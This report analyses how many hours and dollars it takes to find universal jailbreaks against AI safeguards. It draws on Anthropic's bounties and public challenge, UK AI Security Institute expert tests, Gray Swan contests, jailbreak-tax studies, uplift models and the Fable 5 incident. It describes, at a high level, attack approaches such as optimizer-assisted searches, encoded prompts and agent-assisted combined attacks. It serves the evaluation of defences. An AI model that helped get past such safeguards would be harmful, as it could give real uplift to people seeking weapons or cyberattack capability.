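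Checking that a jailbreak works broadly adds to the cost. Timm and colleagues assume that an attacker needs 103 tries to be confident of a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5 and chemical weapons, they estimate that testing each candidate on eight requests before running the full check cuts the expected cost from $719 to $102.

Finally, the developer may patch the model during the attack. Suppose a patch arrives after 20 hours and cuts each optimizer-assisted idea's chance of success from 20% to 2%. The chance that the attacker fails to break the model within 40 hours rises only from 2% to 11%, because the attacker has an 86% chance of succeeding before the patch arrives. Testers should end each person's record when a patch is installed and start a new one, since the people are now attacking a different system. They should also note who worked on the old version, because what those people learned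 may help them attack the new one.

### Measuring ideas and their chance of success

Measuring how long people take to find a jailbreak gives only the product of r and s, so a tool that gives people twice as many ideas would produce the same results as one that makes each idea twice as likely to work. The difference matters to a developer because hiring more red-teamers would improve the tests most if ideas are scarce, while better optimizers would help more if people have plenty of ideas but rarely make them work.

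To estimate r, testers would have to count distinct ideas per hour of actual work. Logs of attempts are a poor substitute. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an online game in which more than a million players have submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses during a combined 25 years of play. That is about one every 20 seconds, much faster than people think of new approaches. The Crucible logs that Mulla and colleagues analysed record the time and result of every attempt, but someone would have to mark where each new idea begins. The success rate per attempt varied from 28% on the easiest puzzle to 0.03% on the hardest, so an average over all puzzles would not be a useful estimate of s.

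Working hours are also hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated them by dividing time into equal blocks and counting a red-teamer as active in any block with at least one query. It used the block length that best matched the hours people reported in a survey. But people may overstate their hours, and the method can miss long stretches of thinking without queries. Asking people to log their ideas and breaks as they work would probably be more accurate.

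To estimate s, testers could have experts write down each idea before trying it, then randomly assign the idea to manual work or an optimizer. If the true chances of success were 4% and 20%, about 65 ideas in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours per idea, the test would take about 260 hours of expert time. The ideas should come from several people, because one person's ideas tend to resemble each other.

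This experiment would not show whether having an optimizer changes how many ideas people produce. They might spend their time supervising searches, or find new ideas in the results. Measuring this effect would require randomly assigning people or their working days instead of single ideas.

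## What bug bounties and expert teams found, in hours

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses in a system, and AI companies use bounties to search for jailbreaks. Most published figures on how long people take to break well-defended models come from bounties, public contests and tests by small expert teams. These figures can look contradictory because the systems and attackers differed, and testers counted the hours in different ways. In one bounty, people worked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while experts at the UK AI Security Institute have jailbroken leading models in less than a working day.

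### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic ran the 3,000-hour bounty to test an early version of its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic invited 405 of them, including university researchers, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

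An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for harmful detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total. Participants sent 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five answers that counted, and the most successful person had six across all their reports.

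More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained an answer to the hardest. A universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer every question, so the same attackers might have found one if the list had left out a few of the hardest questions.

Participants had some help that real attackers would lack. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the bounty, told them which answers in a report had passed and let them resubmit it once. But the prototype was too strict to put into service, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude's users. The bounty is therefore good evidence that very cautious classifiers can resist a group like this one, but weaker evidence about a product people could use.

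One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error and did not count it. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but a test of a complete product should count such breaks because a real attacker could use a weakness in either the classifier or the software around it.

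### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to pass.

According to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and four participants (one a team of two) passed them on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

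Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000. It did not announce the first prizes until the third day, when it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. All the successes came after that. The money may have drawn in stronger attackers, or the winners may have needed several days.

Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, over more than 300,000 chat interactions. These figures cover only people who passed at least one level. In all, 13,960 people tried the challenge, and they spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it. The effort per universal jailbreak was therefore about 3,700 hours or an estimated 10,000 or more, depending on who is counted. Anthropic left out people who passed no levels to focus on those with jailbreaking experience, which is reasonable, but this also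 excludes many hours of failed attempts.

The grader made the challenge easier than a real attack. A real attacker could test an answer only by following its instructions, which would take far longer and require some skill. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses.

In a later summary, Anthropic says that a bug bounty for its first classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. This seems to refer to the public challenge, because the earlier bounty produced none.

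### What zero breaks proves

If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on λ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is ln(20)/T, or about 3/T. For the bounty's 3,000 hours, the bound is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the prototype had been easier to break than that, the bounty would have had more than a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

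This is an upper bound, so the true rate could be much lower or even zero. The bound depends on treating all the hours as interchangeable, and the table shows how it changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest rate consistent with no breaks |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 hours count equally | One per 1,000 hours |
| All hours count equally, but there were 4,720 | One per 1,580 hours |
| All hours count equally, but there were 7,417 | One per 2,480 hours |
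| Each person spent 10 of their 16 hours learning the system | One per 390 hours after learning |
| Only a tenth of the 3,000 hours came from people with enough skill | One per 100 skilled hours |

The second and third rows reflect uncertainty about the total. Anthropic's central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious figure near the low end of that range. The estimate relies on a survey, and if respondents overstated their hours, the whole range is too high.

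The last two rows matter more. Three thousand hours among 183 people is an average of about 16 hours each, or 26 using the central estimate. If a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of sustained work, 183 people who each stop after 16 will never find it, even though they spend about 3,000 hours in total. This is a realistic concern because in a later bounty, the people who found universal jailbreaks reported spending 27 hours on average, and against a stronger system the only person who found one needed 100. Some participants in the first bounty presumably worked much longer than the average, but their hours would be only part of the total.

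The bound is even weaker if only some of the testers were capable of finding a universal jailbreak. If those testers contributed only 300 of the 3,000 hours, the bound for them is one universal jailbreak per 100 hours. A capable person working full-time for two weeks could then have up to a 55% chance of success. Readers can't calculate this if the developer reports only the total hours.

Counting people instead of hours avoids some of these problems. If none of 183 people succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1.6% for similar people spending similar time. At that upper bound, about 16 of every 1,000 such attackers would succeed, and a popular chatbot may face many more than 1,000.

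Attackers found no universal jailbreak in the bounty and one in the public challenge, but the two systems' defences could easily be equally strong. If attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average against either system, the same arithmetic gives a 44% chance that a 3,000-hour bounty would find none.

### Later bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on four more systems that Anthropic tested with bounties, offering top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Each round had eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

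| System | Queries | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time finders reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks prompts and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average, for universal jailbreaks |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours, for the universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage system, in which a cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average, for high-risk breaks |
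| Production system, in which a check of the model's internal activity replaces the cheap classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours, for the high-risk break |

The top row shows results for a less strict version of the design that had survived more than 3,000 hours of attacks in the first bounty. This version refused only 0.07% of production traffic instead of about 44%, and attackers found four universal jailbreaks. Strictness may not be the only reason, because the prizes were also larger and the classifiers protected a newer model. Still, it would have been wrong to cite the first bounty's result of zero universal jailbreaks as evidence about the design in general.

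Anthropic concludes that the production system was the most robust of the four because it had the fewest high-risk breaks per query. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. If the production system were as easy to break as the earlier design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, one or none would happen 48% of the time, so the results give almost no reason to think the production system is more robust than the two-stage one. There is stronger evidence that the production system costs much less to run.

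Anthropic also changed the rules between rounds. For the two-stage and production systems, it gave participants sample questions with the scoring criteria, stopped counting their queries against a limited credit, and raised the top prize to $35,000. These changes should have helped attackers, which makes the low number of breaks more impressive. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the new ones may have been harder.

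On the production system, the person who found the high-risk break reported 30 hours of work, while all participants together, including those who failed, worked an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in that time, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is one per 580 hours, even if all the hours were interchangeable. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports a bounty of more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5, which would give a bound of about one per 330 hours.

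*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that nobody in its bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, despite 569,000 queries. A footnote adds that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't give the number of experts or their hours, so we can't tell whether skill or tools made the difference. Experts who combine their own work with automation may still find universal jailbreaks when a large, paid crowd has found none.

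### Which tools people used

Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak explicitly allows automated methods, and some participants in the first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks. Bounty results usually count as human red-teaming, but none of the published totals separate manual hours from assisted ones.

The pace of the queries also doesn't show whether participants used automated tools. In the production round, participants made about 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds. In the public challenge, the 339 people who passed a level averaged about 81 chat interactions an hour. A program could easily produce either pace, but so could a person making small edits and resending the same prompt.

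Automation can also inflate the count of hours. For the production round, Anthropic counted working time in five-minute blocks of activity, so a program that sent one query every five minutes overnight could add eight hours to the total without anyone working. Some of the 1,736 hours may therefore be machine time, and if so, the bound of one break per 580 hours of human work is too optimistic. Testers could avoid this by asking participants to label automated sessions or by giving them separate access keys for programs.

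### Prizes and the cost of a break

An unclaimed $15,000 prize is weak evidence that a jailbreak costs more than $15,000, because people decide whether to take part based on their chance of winning as well as the size of the prize. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average, the prize works out to $15 an hour. Many skilled people could earn ten times that elsewhere, so the prize might go unclaimed only because the people most able to win it had better-paid work.

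A claimed prize is also a poor guide to attacker effort, because there is no reason for its size to match the value of the work. Anthropic promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak in its public challenge and received one. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, the 3,700 hours behind that result would have cost $555,000. Most participants earned nothing, and many probably took part out of curiosity or for the reputation. Someone who needed only 30 hours, like the finder of the high-risk break in the production system, would have done $4,500 worth of work at the same wage.

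A bounty's payment rules also affect which jailbreaks people look for. The first bounty paid participants for jailbreaks that answered only some of the questions, and it paid the full amount for any answer with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that stronger incentives might have led participants to more powerful attacks. Anthropic later paid less for jailbreaks that answered only a few questions, and added 5% to the reward for each answer with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail.

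Some people who find a jailbreak may not report it, because reporting lets the developer block the technique and makes it useless for anything else. They might prefer to sell it, use it, or save it for a later contest with a larger prize. A technique that also works on other companies' models is worth even more. A prize that goes only to the first finder encourages quick reporting, but gives everyone else less reason to continue once somebody has won. Some finders may also prefer publicity to prize money. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak.

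A bounty's results don't show how many findings people kept to themselves. If no one reports a break, the developer can put an upper bound only on the rate of *reported* breaks. Hiring red-teamers by the hour reduces this problem, because they get paid whether or not they succeed and have less reason to hide a success.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Expert teams avoid several of these difficulties. Their members are skilled and can spend days on one system, and a government institute has no obvious reason to withhold a jailbreak from the developer. But the teams' results come from very few trials.

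The best-known figures from the UK AI Security Institute, 10 minutes for one model and just over 7 hours for a later one, both come from tests with requests about biological misuse. They measure the expert time needed to find a universal attack that got the model to comply with most of the harmful requests. The comparison does not include how many people worked on each test or which tools they used. The institute's staff use automated tools in some tests, such as the algorithm that sent thousands of prompts in the session The New York Times described, so seven hours of expert effort could have involved many more hours of computing, or none. The figures also don't account for what the experts had learned from attacking earlier models.

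Each figure describes a single successful attack. If the hazard is constant, meaning that an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next hour, one result of seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average from about 2 to 280 hours. The ratio between the two models is even less certain, because with only one trial per model, a measured ratio of 42 is compatible with a true ratio from just over 1 to more than 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less than a constant hazard implies, so the real uncertainty should be smaller, but "40 times harder" is still a very rough estimate. A better reason to believe that safeguards improved is that a public technique worked on the older model, while the newer one required a new technique.

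The institute also found large differences between models released at about the same time. Some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Effort could vary just as much within a single model, depending on the request. Jailbreaks for biological misuse usually took much longer to find than those for other harmful requests, partly because some developers add monitors that cover only certain subjects. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. An expert-time figure therefore applies to one model and one category of request, and a developer could make an uneven defence look strong by quoting only its best category.

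As in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, more capable models were not reliably better defended. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

The institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, from April 2026, also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns, according to OpenAI. OpenAI then made changes, but the institute couldn't verify the final system because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before those changes, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for the released one.

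The similar times, six hours for the cybersecurity test and seven for the biology test, don't show that the two models were about equally well defended. The institute usually finds biology harder to break, so six hours on cybersecurity may reflect relatively strong safeguards. It may also reflect a lucky idea, since this result, like the biology one, comes from a single attack.

OpenAI reports no hours for its other tests of GPT-5.5. In biology, expert red-teamers got the model to produce harmful answers through sustained effort, but a separate classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks. The final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from these tests and from separate cybersecurity tests by outside red-teamers. This was a static test, since it used only attacks that testers had already reported. It shows that OpenAI fixed the known problems, but gives little idea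 of how long an expert would need to find a new one.

### Why experts and bounties disagree

The result of Anthropic's first bounty looks surprising given the institute's pace. The institute's experts averaged one universal jailbreak per seven hours against the newer of their two models. A bounty participant who was equally effective would have had a 90% chance of finding one within 16 hours, yet none of the 183 participants reported one. Either almost none of them were that skilled, the prototype was much harder to break than the institute's model, or someone found a jailbreak and didn't report it.

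The prototype was probably harder to break, given how much harmless traffic it refused. But its strictness can't explain the result for the two-stage system, where experts outside the bounty succeeded after the bounty had failed. For a system like that, a crowd's hours are a poor substitute for expert hours, so a developer that wants to know whether anyone can break a model within a week should hire experts. To estimate how often the public will break it, the developer needs a crowd, which also tries approaches that a small team might never consider.

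### Tests of newer models

Developers have continued to use outside teams since GPT-5.5, but they have published fewer figures for the hours involved. By late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute did not appear to have announced on its blog a newer figure for expert time spent on any company's safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that closely resemble combined attacks. Four private red-teaming organizations, all experienced with OpenAI's models, used human experts and automated tools. OpenAI gave them more information than ordinary users receive, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. A jailbreak qualified only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid without badly damaging the model's abilities. None of the four found a jailbreak that met this standard.

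This result is more relevant to a serious attacker than a zero from a general bounty, because the teams had skill, tools and inside information. But the system card doesn't report how many hours they worked, so nobody can calculate an upper bound on the jailbreak rate. Assuming all hours were interchangeable, the result would rule out rates above about one jailbreak per 130 hours if each team worked for 100 hours, or one per 1,300 hours if each worked for 1,000.

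OpenAI reports that part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to one chip running for almost 23 years. This figure includes only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the programs attacking it. At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour, that computing would have cost $300,000, far more than any prize in Anthropic's bounties.

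In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop software exploits, and it added protections against them. The outside teams' count of zero therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra had no such weaknesses when testing began. OpenAI had an important advantage because it could use the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. It may also have found and blocked the easiest jailbreaks before the outside teams could use them. According to the system card, some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind, and the aim is to make them slow and laborious to find.

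### Gray Swan's public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for developers, has run public jailbreaking contests since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that contestants in the first contest jailbroke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

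The contest times measure calendar time, not hours of work. If 500 people each spent two hours on a model during its first day, "within a day" would mean up to 1,000 hours of effort. Contest times can show which models were jailbroken first, as long as the models attracted similar attention, but they can't be compared with the institute's figures.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a contest on prompt injection against AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring the contest, which has $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2. Contestants must direct each AI agent they use, and anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving faces a ban from future contests. Gray Swan has good safety reasons for this rule, but it prevents the contest from measuring what fully automated attackers would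 achieve.

The new contests also require more technical skill, because participants have to set up and test attacks on agents. Tricking a chatbot mainly took persistence and being good with words, and the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. About 15,000 people had joined the contests' online community, and he said keeping them engaged had taken a lot of work.

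A shrinking pool of attackers makes it harder to compare contests over time. If a model takes longer to break in 2026 than its predecessor did in 2024, its safeguards may be stronger, or fewer capable people may have attacked it. Organizers could separate these explanations by including the same older model in every contest. If contestants take longer to break that model too, the attackers have changed. The developer would have to keep the older model's safeguards unchanged.

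Attacks from past contests can also be used to test later models. OpenAI reports results for 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from contests in early 2026. Within 15 attempts per scenario, they had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra clearly resists these existing attacks better, but the people who wrote them were attacking other models and had no chance to adapt to it. Fredrikson thinks newcomers could still learn to do so fairly quickly, and that even an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

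## From the cost of a jailbreak to the risk it creates

To estimate how much harm a jailbreak will cause, a developer needs to know how many people will use it and what they will gain from it, as well as how many hours it takes to find. A jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find may be used once by one person or copied by thousands. It may unlock something dangerous or only information that a search engine would provide.

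### One discovery, many users

Suppose somebody spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak that takes 15 minutes to apply. If the finder publishes it and 1,000 people use it, the average effort is 21 minutes per person, which includes 15 minutes to apply it and a 6-minute share of the discovery time. A tester who reported the effort as 100 hours would overstate it by a factor of 400 for everyone except the finder.

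How many people benefit from a jailbreak depends on how fast the developer responds. In a simple model, the expected harm per year is j × u × d × h, where j is the number of jailbreaks that reach attackers in a year, u is the number of people who use each one per day, d is the number of days until a patch, and h is the average harm per use. If attackers' total effort stays the same, doubling the hours needed to find a jailbreak halves j and therefore the expected harm. Halving the time to a patch reduces the expected harm by the same amount.

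A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, and a group that keeps one private may use it for months. This is partly why Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. Anthropic says the policy had real downsides with customers but let it study and block jailbreaks.

Bans make a jailbreak take more effort to reuse. Suppose a known technique gets an account banned after every ten harmful requests, and opening a new account takes five hours because the developer checks identities. A project that needs 200 requests would then take about 100 hours, even though the attacker spent no effort finding the technique.

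### What the attacker gets in return

Attackers also have alternatives, such as textbooks, weaker models and open-weight models without safeguards. If jailbreaking a model takes longer than its answers would save, a sensible attacker will use something else. A jailbreak that takes forty hours might put off someone who is just curious, but not a group that expects it to save them six months.

The answers may also be worse than the model's normal ones. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Judging whether a set of weapon instructions is any good takes an expert, so they used questions with known answers instead. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers that came back were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

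tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures the quality of answers separately from how often the jailbreak works.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack that had another language model rewrite the request cut its accuracy to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. An attack that filled the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it damaged the answers. An attack success rate that counts any non-refusal can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker obtains.

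They also found that the tax was about as high for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. A year later, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found the opposite. When they tested 28 jailbreaks on multiple-choice biology questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%.

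The choice of jailbreaks may explain the disagreement. In the Anthropic test, 19 of the 28 disguised the text with a code, and stronger models are better at decoding. An attack that rewrites a request may lose the original question, and then even a stronger model can't answer it.

Strong classifiers don't always force attackers to use elaborate jailbreaks that spoil the answers. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more, but Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute. It got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers on three models and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that evaded the classifier more successfully did no more damage to the answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers less accurate when they argue that a model is safe.

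That seems right for single questions, though most of the other 27 jailbreaks no longer get past current classifiers. Long projects may be different. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers in a row, the attacker can't check any of them, and the model is normally right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is about 12%. A tax of 7.7% lowers the model's accuracy to 83% and that chance to about 2.5%. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% even with a version of Opus 4.6, which suggests that losses accumulate.

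### Turning red-team hours into an estimate of risk

Google DeepMind researchers wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that red-teaming could measure the difficulty of reaching a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. A month later, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues proposed a way to relate the two in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

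The developer first asks experts on the threat to write harmful requests that represent the path to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them. They may work in any order and use whatever a real attacker could, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale online. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards), so the score reflects any jailbreak tax. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve that shows how many requests they got answered as their hours increased.

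When a red-teamer would have been banned during this test, the developer tells them and adds hours to their recorded time. It doesn't ban them, because they would then spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. A second red team finds out how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

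Clymer and colleagues then convert hours into risk with what they call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The developer calculates R with its protected model available and again with no AI assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

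Safeguards affect the result by delaying attackers. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model makes Q requests per month, so that r requests take r/Q months. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) months, then

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q),

where p₁ is the curve for the unprotected model and p₂ is the curve for the protected one. The attacker has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

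An invented example shows why the shape of E(r) matters. In one version, the safeguards resist every request, so a month of work takes three months. In the other, the attacker spends a week finding a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards cause no further delay. The table gives the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | No AI assistant | Model without safeguards | Each month of work takes three | Universal jailbreak after a week |
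|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 3.6% |
| 12 months | 20% | 3% | 15% | 5.2% | 14.7% |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.8% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 4.4% |

Safeguards that fail completely after a week remove less than a tenth of the risk the model adds, compared with about four-fifths for safeguards that resist every request. Yet a 40-hour week is several times longer than the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed for their best-known jailbreaks. Novices would probably be slower, but a week's delay offers little protection by itself against someone prepared to work for months.

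Fast patching can make attackers repeat the work of finding a jailbreak, which they would otherwise do once. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a novice could use at most three answers a day. If every patch worked, a jailbreak would yield about three useful answers before the attacker needed another. At 40 hours per jailbreak, 60 answers would take 800 hours. To reproduce this in the test, the developer also patches whenever a red-teamer has obtained three answers.

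Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is about to exceed its limit. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices needed time to make use of the answers.

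This reasoning works only for slow projects. Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to apply where a few requests could cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks are probably fast-moving threats. Clymer and colleagues also call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and most of its inputs are expert judgements. The number of attempts per year is fixed in the model, although more people could try after hearing about a working jailbreak.

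The model also assumes that time is the only attacker resource the AI assistant affects, which matters for combined attacks. At one cent per query, a novice's $30,000 would buy three million queries. An optimizer could use those queries to make E(r) much smaller, so red-teamers without such a tool or budget would produce a curve that makes the safeguards look too strong. Clymer and colleagues' rule that red-teamers should have at least the resources of a real attacker would prevent this, but only if the developer pays for the tools.

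### The Fable 5 case

People can also agree that a jailbreak was easy but disagree about how dangerous it was, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic launched the model on June 9, describing it as "made safe for general use". Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to ITPro, Anthropic said that neither more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing nor outside red-teaming organizations had produced a universal jailbreak.

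According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the model card released at launch also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on only some kinds of request. But a reader who saw only the bounty figure would have overestimated the effort experts needed to make progress.

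Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. They said on X that they had used several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. If they did use agents this way, it was a combined attack. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It added that talking the model out of a refusal does not switch off the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. Outsiders had little basis for judging from the screenshots who was right.

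The report that led to the export controls came from the Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. For one vulnerability, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that queried Fable 5 once a minute. The script recorded the model going offline at 9:59 p.m.

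The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. CNAS writes that officials acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It supported the government's right to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but argued that applying the standard used in this case to every company would essentially halt new releases.

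Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. According to Willison, she concluded that the model had done routine defensive work and was behaving as intended. Turning its answers into working test scripts had also taken several manual steps. In her view, removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing software, so the controls harmed the people defending American systems.

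When Anthropic then compared models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. If these results hold, the jailbreak gave an attacker no advantage, however little effort it took.

This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report, which were already known or planted by the researchers, but weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so a technique that worked on easy flaws might also have worked on hard ones. A more informative test would have applied the technique to flaws that weaker models could not find. Until somebody had done that, the government had some reason for caution, though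 shutting off a model for all its users was drastic.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and it lifted the controls on June 30. CyberScoop describes an agreement with the Commerce Department that included new guardrails and classifiers. Anthropic said its new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. It also said government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

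The 99% figure comes from a static test. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt would not delay a program for long, since it could make 100 attempts in under 20 minutes. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce", and The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points to unanswered questions about how anyone would assess the next jailbreak.

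### A draft scale for severity

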